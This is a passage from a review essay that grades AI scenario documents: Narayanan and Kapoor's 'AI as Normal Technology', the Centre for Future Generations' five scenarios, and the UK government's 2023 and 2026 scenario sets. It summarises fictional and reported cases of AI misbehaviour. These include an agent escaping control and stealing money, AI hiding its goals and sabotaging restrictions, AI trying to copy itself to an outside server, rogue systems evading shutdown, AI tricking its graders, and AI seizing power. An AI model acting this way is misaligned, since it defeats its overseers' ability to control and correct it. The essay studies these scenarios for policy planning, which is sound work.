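They agreed that AI is a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, equally well, faster and more cheaply. Until then, automating one part of AI research would move the bottleneck to another, and AI would spread through the economy fairly gradually. They also agreed that the arrival of strong AGI within the next decade wouldn't be normal at all. They wanted companies to be open about their safety measures, critical systems to stay out of AI's control,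 and governments to watch for rapid AI self-improvement carried out in secret.

The two camps still disagree about whether strong AGI is near. The *AI 2027* team thinks companies will more likely than not build it within ten years, largely by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would need long experience of the real world to get there, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also think people can control AI without solving alignment, while the *AI 2027* team expects every other form of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The dispute about takeoff therefore matters most here of the three that Sarma and colleagues identified.

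According to the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework only "unless and until" some such break occurs. He thinks a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, could end human control and would be a sensible target for regulation.

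These are real concessions, but the tests are hard to apply. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people might not recognise AGI even after someone had built it, and that a breakthrough in capability shouldn't count against their thesis. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offers an easier measure, the "diffusion gap" between the time when AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and the time when it does half of them. A gap of two years would refute the economic argument, and a gap of thirty would support it.

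Kapoor and Narayanan are also collecting their own evidence. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) introduces a series of long, realistic tests meant to update expectations. In the first test, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention.

### Capability and adoption in 2026

AI capabilities advanced faster in 2026 than even the joint statement anticipated. In September, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

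These proofs don't contradict the claim that the economy changes slowly, because publishing a theorem doesn't require companies to reorganise. They do count against the joint forecast that AI probably still won't discover new science independently in early 2029. A defender could answer that mathematics isn't quite science and that Alpöge took part in one of the proofs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI improves quickly, and open-ended tasks. Computer-checked proofs are a good example of the first kind.

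Both camps had also expected that AI wouldn't work alone for long periods before strong AGI. By May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, saw "mounting evidence" that agents could do so on some kinds of task.

The evidence against the prediction about persuasion is stronger. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't refute the exact prediction, because giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made that objection to an earlier test. But they based the prediction on the view that trained people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, and a nearly threefold difference is strong evidence against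 that view.

The record on adoption looks much more like what "AI as Normal Technology" predicts. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. This fits the claim that organisations take a long time to turn better tools into higher productivity. But it isn't evidence for one camp over the other, because both expect gradual diffusion before strong AGI.

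Studies of young workers bear on the claim that jobs will change gradually. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found a larger fall in permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but no visible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

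If the Stanford result is due to AI, employers can stop recruiting beginners well before they reorganise their companies, and one group of workers may feel the effects years before they appear in productivity figures. The transition would then be less gentle than "decades" suggests, but this wouldn't refute the essay, which lists heavy job losses in particular occupations among the risks of normal technology.

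### Who has to reconsider

"AI as Normal Technology" gives readers who expect superintelligence soon good reasons to separate what a model can do from what an economy does with it. Anyone who forecasts mass unemployment from models' test scores has to explain how firms will overcome each obstacle to adoption. The essay gives readers who expect superintelligence less reason to change their minds about danger, because it rejects their idea of superintelligence early on and bases much of its safety case on that rejection.

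*AI as Normal Technology* mostly confirmed what business readers already believed. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people leading AI strategy in various industries had been thinking along the same lines, but the hype had made them begin to doubt themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, suggests that the essay may be popular mainly because people want it to be true.

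Officials may take even more comfort from "AI as Normal Technology". A course page at Aalborg University in Denmark summarises the essay as saying that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control, and concludes that, on that view, Denmark could rely more on adapting its present rules. But the essay also recommends that governments fund research on risks, gather evidence and strengthen social safety nets, and Kapoor and colleagues have since called for serious reform of institutions. A review in the legal journal Jotwell adds that the argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Officials therefore have plenty to reconsider, though the essay's title makes it easy for them to read no further.

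### The grades

These grades apply to the essay as an account of causes. It describes one general future, so it gets no grade for differentiation.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Partly met | History and the productivity figures support slow economic change. The case for safety has less support, because AI can do harm before anyone adopts it and governments have neglected resilience. |
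| Internal consistency | Met | Slow adoption, gradual testing, ordinary control and resilience fit together. The authors treat misuse separately, since attackers don't have to wait for adoption. |
| Visible driving uncertainties | Partly met | The authors say which policies would help even if they are wrong, and later named recursive self-improvement as a threat to their thesis. They don't follow a future in which it happens, and they leave out military AI. |
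| Challenge | Partly met | Readers who expect sudden economic change get good reasons to reconsider. Many business readers and officials find their expectations confirmed. |
| Traceability | Met | The authors set out their assumptions and the links between the stages clearly enough for the *AI 2027* team to dispute them one by one. They don't show how they chose the median outcome. |

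## Five futures from the Centre for Future Generations

The works discussed so far each develop one general future in detail, with at most two endings. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote five scenarios for policymakers, each with two endings. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) published them together in *Advanced AI* in July. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, because they want officials to discuss the decisions that lead to each future.

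| Scenario | What sets its course | The two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs short, agents stay unreliable and investors withdraw. | *A bright winter*: modest, cheap AI spreads and people have time to adapt. *Decentralised mayhem*: hackers use a freely available model for a wave of cyberattacks. |
| Big AI | Agents work well under supervision, and a few American companies dominate. | *The agent economy*: a European company and open models keep some competition alive. *Silicon blackmail*: American companies suspend services in Europe in a fight over regulation. |
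| Diplomacy | An agent called Nova escapes its developer's control and steals about $140,000, which frightens governments into cooperating. | *Licensed utopia*: researchers learn to align AI, and dozens of countries agree to license its developers. *Unstable pause*: alignment research falls behind and rivalry returns. |
| Arms race | The United States and China set up state-backed AI projects. | *Hot war*: China invades Taiwan. *Multipolar world*: a blockade and nuclear threats end in an uneasy truce that Europe helps to monitor. |
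| Take-off | AI systems take over AI research and surpass people. | *The cognitive revolution*: AI runs a rich world, mostly in people's interest. *Loss of control*: misaligned AI systems seize power. |

About 20 experts gave feedback, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* and Tom Davidson, the critic of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Some of their feedback changed the stories. For example, *Arms race* originally led to war, but reviewers thought the two powers might settle into a long standoff, so the Centre added a second ending.

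Some events in the set also appear in *AI 2027*. In *Arms race*, Chinese spies delay stealing an American model because they expect only one chance, and then succeed with an insider's help. In *Loss of control*, rival AI systems build a joint successor, as they do in the race ending of *AI 2027*. An event that appears in both works shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

### Nine factors and 512 combinations

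The team started with 25 factors that could change major decisions and kept nine, each a yes-or-no question. It dropped those it considered too early in the chain of causes, such as a global recession, or too late, such as job losses. The Centre for Future Generations promises the full list of 25 but names only 22.

| Factor | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably does well-defined office tasks of more than five steps |
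| Automated AI research | AI agents could make the whole of AI research at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | Developers can keep AI to their goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow American lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
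| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open models | The public can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| State-backed race | Washington and Beijing have both launched big projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, accept binding limits on AI development |

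Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team then used morphological analysis to remove combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It published four exclusions:

- neither automated research nor scalable alignment;
- a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead and no agreement;
- powerful open models and inadequate guardrails;
- a state-backed race without automated research.

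The Centre doesn't report how many combinations survive, but anyone can work it out by grouping the factors that share a rule. Automated research, alignment and the race have eight combinations, and the rules remove three. The American lead, the front-runner and the agreement also have eight, and lose one. Open models and guardrails have four and lose one. No rule affects useful agents, which leaves both answers open. The total is

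5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

The rules therefore remove 59 per cent of the combinations. Ritchey (2022) writes in *General Morphological Analysis* that such checks can typically remove 90 or even 99 per cent. The Centre doesn't claim that its four rules are complete, and at least one obvious candidate is missing. In 84 of the 210 combinations, AI can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do a six-step office task.

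### What the four rules remove

Ritchey distinguishes exclusions based on logical contradictions, empirical judgements and norms, and asks analysts to label the normative ones clearly. The Centre bases its exclusion rules on contradictions and judgements, but also on relevance to policymakers.

The rule about alignment removes slow worlds in which alignment is unsolved, because the Centre for Future Generations argues that misalignment matters less if AI never automates research. That is a reason to ignore the alignment question in slow worlds, but the rule keeps only those in which alignment is solved. In all 42 of them, developers have solved one of the field's hardest problems, aligning AI that people can no longer supervise. The team could instead have merged "solved" and "unsolved" into one entry for slow worlds, which would also have given a total of 210.

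The finished stories don't contain this mistake. In *Plateau*, AI systems keep tricking the programs that grade them, and nobody finds a general solution to alignment. Nobody finds one in *Big AI* either, where AI only partly automates research. Read literally, the rule would exclude both scenarios, so the writers evidently followed the reasoning rather than the printed codes.

The rule about front-runners is mostly logical. If an American company is at least a year ahead of everyone, its lead over China can't be less than a year. But the Centre's explanation describes the "narrow" lead as at least a year, the opposite of its own definition, and with that meaning there would be no conflict.

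Even with the correct definition, the rule excludes slightly too many futures. If a Chinese developer were the front-runner, the best American developer would be behind it and therefore less than a year ahead. The rule excludes this future unless there is a multilateral agreement, even though the future is not contradictory.

None of the finished stories depends on the mistake, because none gives any developer a year's lead over all its rivals. An official worried about one company being far ahead of the rest will therefore find no story about it, although 90 of the 210 combinations have a clear front-runner. The online edition of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* puts control by a single dominant actor at one end of its main scale, but *Big AI* has five large companies.

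The Centre meant its rule about open models to exclude worlds where powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it finds such worlds less relevant rather than unlikely. But the rule's printed codes pair open models with inadequate guardrails, which appears to describe the worlds with misuse that it wanted to keep. Correcting the code would leave the total at 210, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the error. The factor's definition adds to the confusion, because safeguards in closed models can work perfectly while criminals misuse an open one.

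Here too the stories follow the explanation. Hackers exploit an open model in *Decentralised mayhem*, and terrorists use one to plan the release of a virus in *Take-off*. The omission still matters, because a minister considering a ban on powerful open models also needs to see a future in which such models do much good and little harm. *A bright winter* comes closest to showing this, but many of its open models are older or smaller.

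The rule about the race is an empirical judgement. In its background analysis, the Centre for Future Generations expects that governments wouldn't nationalise leading AI companies if progress slowed, because they wouldn't feel enough urgency. But governments can also act on what they expect AI to become, as they do in *Arms race*. The American President starts a secret project in the second half of 2026, after a model finds unknown flaws in widely used software. Research speeds up dramatically only from late 2027, partly because the project combines three companies' methods. The race therefore helps to bring about the automation that, under the rule, has to come first.

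Yes-or-no factors can't show this order. By 2028 the story has both a race and rapidly accelerating research, so it appears to pass. If the automation had failed, the same story would have ended with a race but no rapid acceleration, and two governments would have spent heavily on a technology that disappointed them. The set excludes that combination, although a finance ministry could learn a lot from it.

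If the Centre had applied only the rules about front-runners and the race, 336 combinations would have remained. It removed 126 of these because it found them less relevant, not because they couldn't happen. Readers can see this, and the errors in the codes, only because the Centre published its method. *AI 2027* and the Sable story may rest on equally doubtful exclusions, but they give no such rules for readers to check.

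### From 210 combinations to ten stories

The team made the remaining selection through discussion. It grouped similar combinations, decided which groups policymakers most needed to see, and absorbed smaller variations into them. It didn't publish which combinations belong to which story. An outsider can't tell whether the team rejected a story about a clear front-runner or never considered one. The Centre for Future Generations also writes both that it had no fixed target for the number of stories and that it aimed for ten at most.

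Several of the discarded factors drive the plots. A shortage of data and an economic downturn help to cause *Plateau*, and both endings of *Arms race* start with a Chinese move against Taiwan. The team had set all three aside as underlying causes of the nine core factors. The nine factors therefore describe each world better than they explain how it came about. Each story partly makes up for this by opening with a list of its assumptions.

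*Plateau* assumes a hard ceiling on AI abilities and no reliable general agents, but one of its endings, *Decentralised mayhem*, contradicts these assumptions. In that ending, a training run five times larger than any public model's produces an agent that works reliably for long periods. A new training method helps to explain the success, but an ending that includes such a method belongs in a scenario where progress resumes.

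The story and the numbers also disagree in *Take-off*. The scenario assumes that the computing power used for training grows more than fivefold a year, while the methodology uses 3.5-fold growth that slows over time. The largest training run of 2024 took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Even if growth never slowed, the largest run of 2028 would take

4.6 × 10²⁶ × 3.5⁴ ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁸ operations.

In the story, the leading models of mid-2028 have already used more than 10²⁹. Several later rounds of training in the story may account for some of the difference. Kosow warned about this kind of mismatch between a narrative and its numerical model. It doesn't change the outcome, but it makes the early date harder to defend.

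### Different causes and different speeds

Özcan and colleagues place the scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development, and admit that they haven't defined the axes precisely. Most of the scenarios also differ in their causes, which makes them a better set than if they differed only in speed. In *Plateau*, AI stalls because data and money run out. In *Big AI*, it works well enough to sell, and the cost of building it keeps competitors out.

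The Centre for Future Generations gives *Diplomacy* and *Arms race* the same initial growth in computing power and the same path of research automation until 2027, but different politics. In *Diplomacy*, an accident makes governments fear AI itself, while in *Arms race* a breakthrough in hacking makes them fear each other. The comparison is useful for policymakers because it shows that similar technology can lead to opposite policies.

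*Take-off* is less distinct. It has the same rivalry and neglect of safety as *Arms race*, but governments support private companies instead of running their own projects. The main difference is that AI research is automated sooner, before war or a treaty interrupts it. *Unstable pause* also loses much of its distinctness by the end, when the United States and China resume competing.

Some endings are more useful than others for learning about decisions. In *Big AI*, much depends on whether American restrictions on open models also apply abroad, which a government can negotiate. The endings of *Take-off* depend on whether AI systems have been hiding their real goals, which nobody in the story knows when it branches in 2030. The last good opportunity to intervene comes in late 2027, when a few researchers suspect deception and their managers dismiss the warning. Kahn and Wiener would have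 wanted the scenario to branch there, while people could still affect the outcome.

There is already evidence against two of the scenarios. In *Plateau*, progress has levelled off by late 2026, but METR's estimate for Anthropic that November pointed to acceleration. Progress could still plateau later than it does in the story.

In *Diplomacy*, AI safety moves to the top of diplomatic agendas within weeks of Nova's theft, and the American President asks companies to pause deployments. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes Nova's escape easier to believe, but it makes the political response look too quick. That September, President Trump rebuffed even the AI companies' own call for a slowdown. A more frightening incident might have a different effect, but the story needs to explain why a theft of $140,000 would be enough.

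### The challenge to business as usual

The intended readers are mainly European policymakers. The Centre's press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, claims that many of them still expect little to change, but the Centre cites no survey of their expectations. *The geopolitics of AGI* also concludes that Europe lacks the awareness and strategy to deal with human-level AI, but it too comes from the Centre, so it is not independent support.

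The scenarios can't support the headline that business as usual is impossible. The team chose them for their relevance to policy and gave them no probabilities, so the absence of an uneventful future reflects only what the team chose to write. *The future of AI* makes the milder claim that non-disruptive scenarios are unlikely, but a set without probabilities can't support that either. One of the scenarios, *A bright winter*, even comes close to business as usual, since by 2029 people increasingly see AI as just another tool.

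The Centre for Future Generations offers evidence from outside its scenarios. For example, the language-learning company Duolingo requires teams to show that AI can't do a job before they hire a person. Such cases show that change has begun in some companies, but they don't show that every future will be disruptive.

*Silicon blackmail* is a better challenge. Daan Juijn, one of the scenarios' authors, has said that the EU's AI Act relies on American companies not wanting to lose the European market. In this ending, the companies suspend their services anyway, and Europe has no adequate replacement. This wouldn't require superintelligent AI. An official who dismisses *Take-off* as science fiction can still ask how public services would cope if their AI supplier left.

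The weak point of *Silicon blackmail* is the companies' motive for leaving, because they would give up a large and profitable market. Juijn offered a more convincing motive a year later. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026), he expects computing power to become so scarce that American providers will have little incentive to keep serving Europe.

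Juijn was discussing *Europe 2031*, a newer scenario he co-wrote, which has a single path. It follows a European Commission employee who can't persuade her superiors to take AI seriously. AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026) reports that the story was debated intensely in European capitals. Weiler (2026), in a response also titled *Europe 2031*, objects that the story leaves its assumptions implicit. The five earlier scenarios make it easier for readers to find the assumption they disagree with, though their emotional impact is probably weaker.

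The Centre has also used the five scenarios to test policies. Its *AI Preparedness* (April 2026) assesses more than forty proposals and recommends twenty that perform well in every scenario. One is a "CERN for AI", a joint research institution named after the European physics laboratory. The Centre had already proposed such an institution, and a body with that name appears in *Diplomacy*. Because the Centre wrote the stories, proposed the policy and judged how well it performs, the result is weak evidence for the policy. But the stories are not simply advertisements for it. In *Unstable pause*, outside researchers can't get access to the most advanced models, which severely limits their alignment work.

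The Centre says on a Manifund funding page, *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, that it presented the scenarios to officials from the European Commission and national governments, and that the scenarios had already influenced some officials' thinking. It gives no example of a decision that changed as a result.

### The grades

These grades apply to the set as a whole, including its published method.

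| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Partly met | The Centre supports the main trends with evidence, but *Diplomacy* relies on a small theft to bring rival governments together. |
| Internal consistency | Partly met | *Decentralised mayhem* breaks the assumptions of *Plateau*, and the numbers for *Take-off* don't match its story. Most of the other endings survive these faults. |
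| Visible driving uncertainties | Met | The authors define nine factors, list each scenario's assumptions and follow different answers to ten endings. They leave out a clear front-runner and a state-backed race that fails to automate research. |
| Challenge | Met | *Silicon blackmail* gives European officials reason to doubt that access to their market will protect them. The claim that business as usual is impossible has much less support. |
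| Traceability | Partly met | Outsiders can check the factors and exclusion rules closely enough to find errors. They can't follow the choice of ten stories from the remaining combinations. |
| Differentiation | Partly met | Four of the scenarios have clearly different causes. *Take-off* differs from *Arms race* mainly in speed, and *Unstable pause* drifts back towards the same rivalry. |

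## The UK government's AI scenarios of 2023 and 2026

The British government has published two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030, so readers can see how the first set aged and what its makers changed in the second. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains five scenarios that officials wrote in 2023, partly for the AI Safety Summit that November. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, contains five new scenarios written with the AI Security Institute and the science department. Both sets leave out new British government policies so that officials can test their own policy ideas against each scenario.

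### From 27 questions to five scenarios

In 2023 the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts, listed 27 open questions about AI and grouped the questions into five "critical uncertainties", factors that are important and hard to predict. Taking two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty gave 32 combinations. The Office used morphological analysis to cut these to 13, and experts voted to help choose the final five scenarios. The Office then scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every uncertainty.

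| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Most capable AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Open-source agents that plan and complete long tasks |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Narrow systems that automate particular jobs, some of them physical |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Tools whose text, voices and video pass as human work |
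| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | A system sold as AGI that can work on one task for weeks |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Tools that need close supervision and struggle with several steps |

The Office doesn't list the 19 combinations it removed or report the votes, but it does publish the experts' views on which outcomes fit together. *AI Disappoints* doesn't match those views. The experts expected slow progress to go with open access, because independent developers would catch up with the big laboratories. The scenario has the lowest possible score for access, even though open-source developers catch up in its story.

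For the 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science kept the five uncertainties, renamed most of them and added job losses as a sixth. It had previously included job losses in the uncertainty about AI use, although a company can use AI widely without dismissing anyone. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each give 64 combinations. The Office says it used the same method as before, but it only describes searching the original 32 combinations.

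| 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation | Most capable AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Beats experts at programming but needs regular human help |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | The same, with open models close behind the best |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Matches an average person at most mental work |
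| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | The same, from 2029 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Beats experts at virtually all mental work, and hides its goals |

Two pairs of scenarios have equally capable AI but turn out differently. In *Slow Burn*, progress slows because data and present designs reach their limits, and cautious organisations give AI little freedom. In *Open Frontier*, conflict in East Asia cuts the supply of chips. Businesses turn to cheap open models, which spread the economic benefits but also help criminals attack faster than anyone can defend. The scenarios therefore show officials that weaker AI wouldn't necessarily mean less disruption.

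### What changed in three years

By 2026 *AI Disappoints* was no longer plausible. In that scenario, AI still has trouble with complex reasoning and high-quality video in 2030. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that by February 2026 leading models could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours about half the time. In March 2024 they could do so only for tasks that take a person four minutes. In the scenario, investors also abandon AI in 2025, causing a brief financial crisis, but outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200 per cent that year.

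The Office acknowledges part of this in an annex, where it matches each new scenario with an old one, explains the main changes, and admits that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". Few scenario developers publish such a list. But the annex has at least one mistake. It shows the access score of *Slow Burn* rising from 1 to 2, while the score in the scenario itself is 3.

The annex also compares scores as if the scale had stayed the same. A capability score of 1 used to mean gradual improvement in systems that answer a prompt and then wait for the next, but now means AI that outperforms experts in software engineering. The annex therefore reports that capability fell from 3 to 1 when *AI "Wild West"* became *Open Frontier*, though the AI in *Open Frontier* is far more capable. Even the Office's slowest scenario now assumes substantial progress by 2030, whereas the Centre for Future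 Generations starts its range with "a new AI winter".

The Government Office for Science says it kept the uncertainties broadly the same, but it dropped several of the smaller questions within them, including whether Britain will have enough people with AI skills, how far the public will shape the use of AI, and whether cooperation on climate change will help cooperation on AI. The Office doesn't explain why. The new questions include whether AI can keep learning after its release and how much freedom to act people will give it.

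A more serious omission is that nobody publicly checked the old scenarios against events. The Government Office for Science had given them 15 "turning points" in 2025. One was that authoritarian states would begin to sell cheap, capable AI worldwide. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of roughly that kind in January 2025, three months before the British public could read the scenario. Another was that a shortage of data centres would push developers towards narrow systems, but the leading companies built general-purpose agents. Checking all 15 would have shown officials which assumed causes had held up.

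The new scenarios have no list of turning points. Each ends instead with an outlook to 2040, so officials get more information about the 2030s but fewer dated events they can check before 2030.

### Slow futures that are already out of date

*Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* may become outdated as quickly as *AI Disappoints* did. In both, progress slows after 2028, and the Government Office for Science says that by 2030 AI can do software tasks that would take an experienced person days. Three working days are about 24 hours, one doubling from the 12-hour tasks AI could do in February 2026. At the Office's estimated doubling time of about seven months, AI would reach 24 hours in September 2026 and a full 40-hour working week in early 2027, well before the slowdown in either scenario begins.

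The seven-month doubling time is also hard to reconcile with the Office's other figures. Growth from four minutes to 12 hours in 23 months is about 7.5 doublings, or one every three months. The Office rightly warns that software tasks are a poor guide to messier work. But both scenarios also describe AI in 2030 as limited at producing new insights, which is hard to believe after the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026.

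### Loss of control and rapid progress

In 2023 the Government Office for Science treated superintelligence as a "wildcard", possible but unlikely by 2030. Its scenario *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge* includes a worry about loss of control, in which evaluators can't tell whether a system behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested.

*Take-Off* is a full scenario about both. Automated research greatly accelerates progress, and from 2029 AI outperforms experts at almost everything. The leading AI acquired hidden goals in training, sabotages work that might restrict it, and controls critical systems. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss the warning because they are in a race with China. Much of this also happens in *AI 2027*.

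The Government Office for Science ends the scenario before the catastrophe, which it mentions only as a possibility in the outlook to 2040. That is a defensible choice for a planning document, because officials can do more about the years before a disaster than about the disaster itself. But the scenario doesn't show who dismissed the warning or what would have changed their minds. Even with British policy left out, the Office could have described the choices of American officials and companies.

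*Open Frontier* also includes some loss of control. Rogue systems gather resources and evade shutdown, although AI is much weaker than in *Take-Off*. The attack on Hugging Face a month after publication makes this easier to believe, but the attack began inside a company with closed models, so the danger isn't limited to a world of open models.

Some difficult futures are still missing. The Office merged *Unpredictable Advanced AI* into *Take-Off* because the two overlapped, but this removed the only future in which anyone can download the most powerful AI. In *Take-Off*, developers stop releasing such models. That might happen, but the Office estimates that open models currently match closed ones after about three months.

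The set also has no scenario in which progress is very fast and AI remains under control. With only one fast scenario, officials can't tell which problems come from speed and which come from hidden goals.

The most surprising gap is that no scenario combines rapid AI progress with slow adoption. The Government Office for Science acknowledges, among the scenarios' limitations, that this could happen, for instance because of legal or organisational barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to it, and 2026 looked rather like it.

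### One baseline for every department

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wants the scenarios to serve as a shared baseline for the whole government. If the Treasury planned for an AI boom and the welfare department for mass unemployment, their plans wouldn't fit together. But a common set has to be short, general and believable to people who don't follow AI, which limits how strange its futures can be. Departments that rely on the same scenarios also share any gaps in them. The set omits slow adoption of very capable AI, so none of the 12 departments whose officials attended the workshops will test a policy against that future unless they add it themselves.

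The Government Office for Science expects departments to add detail to the scenarios, and describes how the health department did so. The department kept the framework but assumed that AI would be highly capable, so it used only *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*. It extended them beyond 2030 and asked clinicians, regulators and others whether they were credible and what they would mean for care. This is a real policy exercise, but the Office doesn't report any health policy that changed as a result. Leaving out *Open Frontier* is also questionable, because cyberattacks regularly disrupt critical infrastructure in that scenario, which matters to hospitals even if AI is less capable.

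The Office says more generally that departments have widely used the first set to test policies, but it doesn't name the policies. It doesn't estimate how likely each new scenario is, which a department with a limited budget would want to know. It does expect a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which implies that *Open Frontier*, with its many competitors, is one of the less likely scenarios.

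*Augmented Growth* creates a different problem for policy tests. In this scenario the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have agreed international safety standards with other allies. The scenario therefore includes British action, which the set is supposed to exclude. An official who wanted to test a proposal for such standards would find them already in place.

The scores can also be misread. A 5 for security means the safest AI, while a 5 for job losses means the most people replaced. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) wrongly describes each scale as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome. One journalist's error is weak evidence, but busy officials could easily make the same mistake.

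### What 32 members of the public thought

The Government Office for Science had a research company, Thinks, discuss the first set of scenarios with 32 people in three places. Each attended one workshop in person and one online. Participants put safety ahead of capability and wanted the government to protect jobs as well as regulate AI. They considered job losses inevitable and thought *Unpredictable Advanced AI* largely plausible, but disagreed about *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*.

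They liked *AI Disappoints* best because it was the least frightening. Some also found it realistic, since earlier technologies had failed to live up to the hype. The scenario was out of date within about two years, so a group's sense of what is plausible can be wrong even about the near future.

The Office admits that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked. It had also deliberately left out largely favourable futures, so the participants' preference for safety over capability partly reflects what they read. Officials and outside experts, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, helped with the 2026 set, but the Office describes no new discussions with the public.

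### A challenge to the hope for growth

In the first report, the Government Office for Science wrote that policymakers were looking to AI as a possible answer to Britain's long stagnation in productivity, which hints at what civil servants expected. That hope largely came true even in the scenario *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, where many people lost their jobs but the economy grew, tax revenues rose and the public finances improved.

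*Transformation Economy*, its successor, reverses the result. AI works well and companies adopt it quickly, yet British growth falls. Only half of those who lose their jobs to AI find new ones, so people spend less, and much of the profit goes to American companies. The government collects less tax on wages and pays out more in welfare. This gives Treasury officials good reason to doubt that successful AI would pay for itself. Oddly, the annex doesn't mention this reversal and lists only a higher score for adoption.

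The mechanism needs more work, however. *Take-Off* has even greater job losses but rapid growth, because the rich spend more and investors build AI infrastructure in Britain. An American partnership controls the best systems in that future, yet the Government Office for Science doesn't explain why the profits wouldn't go abroad there too.

### The grades

The grades for the 2023 set reflect what its authors could have known when they wrote it.

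| Criterion | 2023 set | 2026 set | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Met | Partly met | The first set gave each future a path through 2025, and *AI Disappoints* became implausible only later. The second describes 2030 with few events leading there, and its slow futures underestimate AI that already exists. |
| Internal consistency | Partly met | Partly met | In *AI Disappoints*, the access score contradicts the story. *Augmented Growth* relies on British action that the set excludes, and the slowdown in *Slow Burn* comes too late. |
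| Visible driving uncertainties | Met | Met | Both sets name and score the main open questions and follow different answers. The second leaves out rapid progress with slow adoption. |
| Challenge | Partly met | Met | The first set left superintelligence to a wildcard and let automation improve the public finances. The second gives officials reason to doubt that successful AI will bring growth, and makes loss of control a full scenario. |
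| Traceability | Partly met | Partly met | Outsiders can follow the uncertainties, the evidence and many of the changes. They can't see which combinations the Office rejected in 2023, or how it searched the larger number in 2026. |
| Differentiation | Met | Met | The scenarios differ in who controls AI, how safe it is and how countries behave. In 2026, equally capable AI leads to different futures for stated reasons. |

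## How far ratings of scenario quality can be trusted

If two careful readers grade the same scenario differently, the difference comes from the readers, so their grades are weak evidence about the scenario. Agreement doesn't prove that a grade is right either, since readers can share a mistake.

### Rules that make raters agree

Curnin and colleagues took criteria from the foresight literature and added creativity. They tested with scholars and practitioners how consistently different raters applied these criteria, and planned to use them afterwards on a collection of crisis-management scenarios. Testing first was sensible, because researchers who discover disagreement later may be tempted to explain it away. But agreement about crisis scenarios may not carry over to AI scenarios, because crisis planners can draw on experience of events such as floods, and nobody has experience of a superintelligence.

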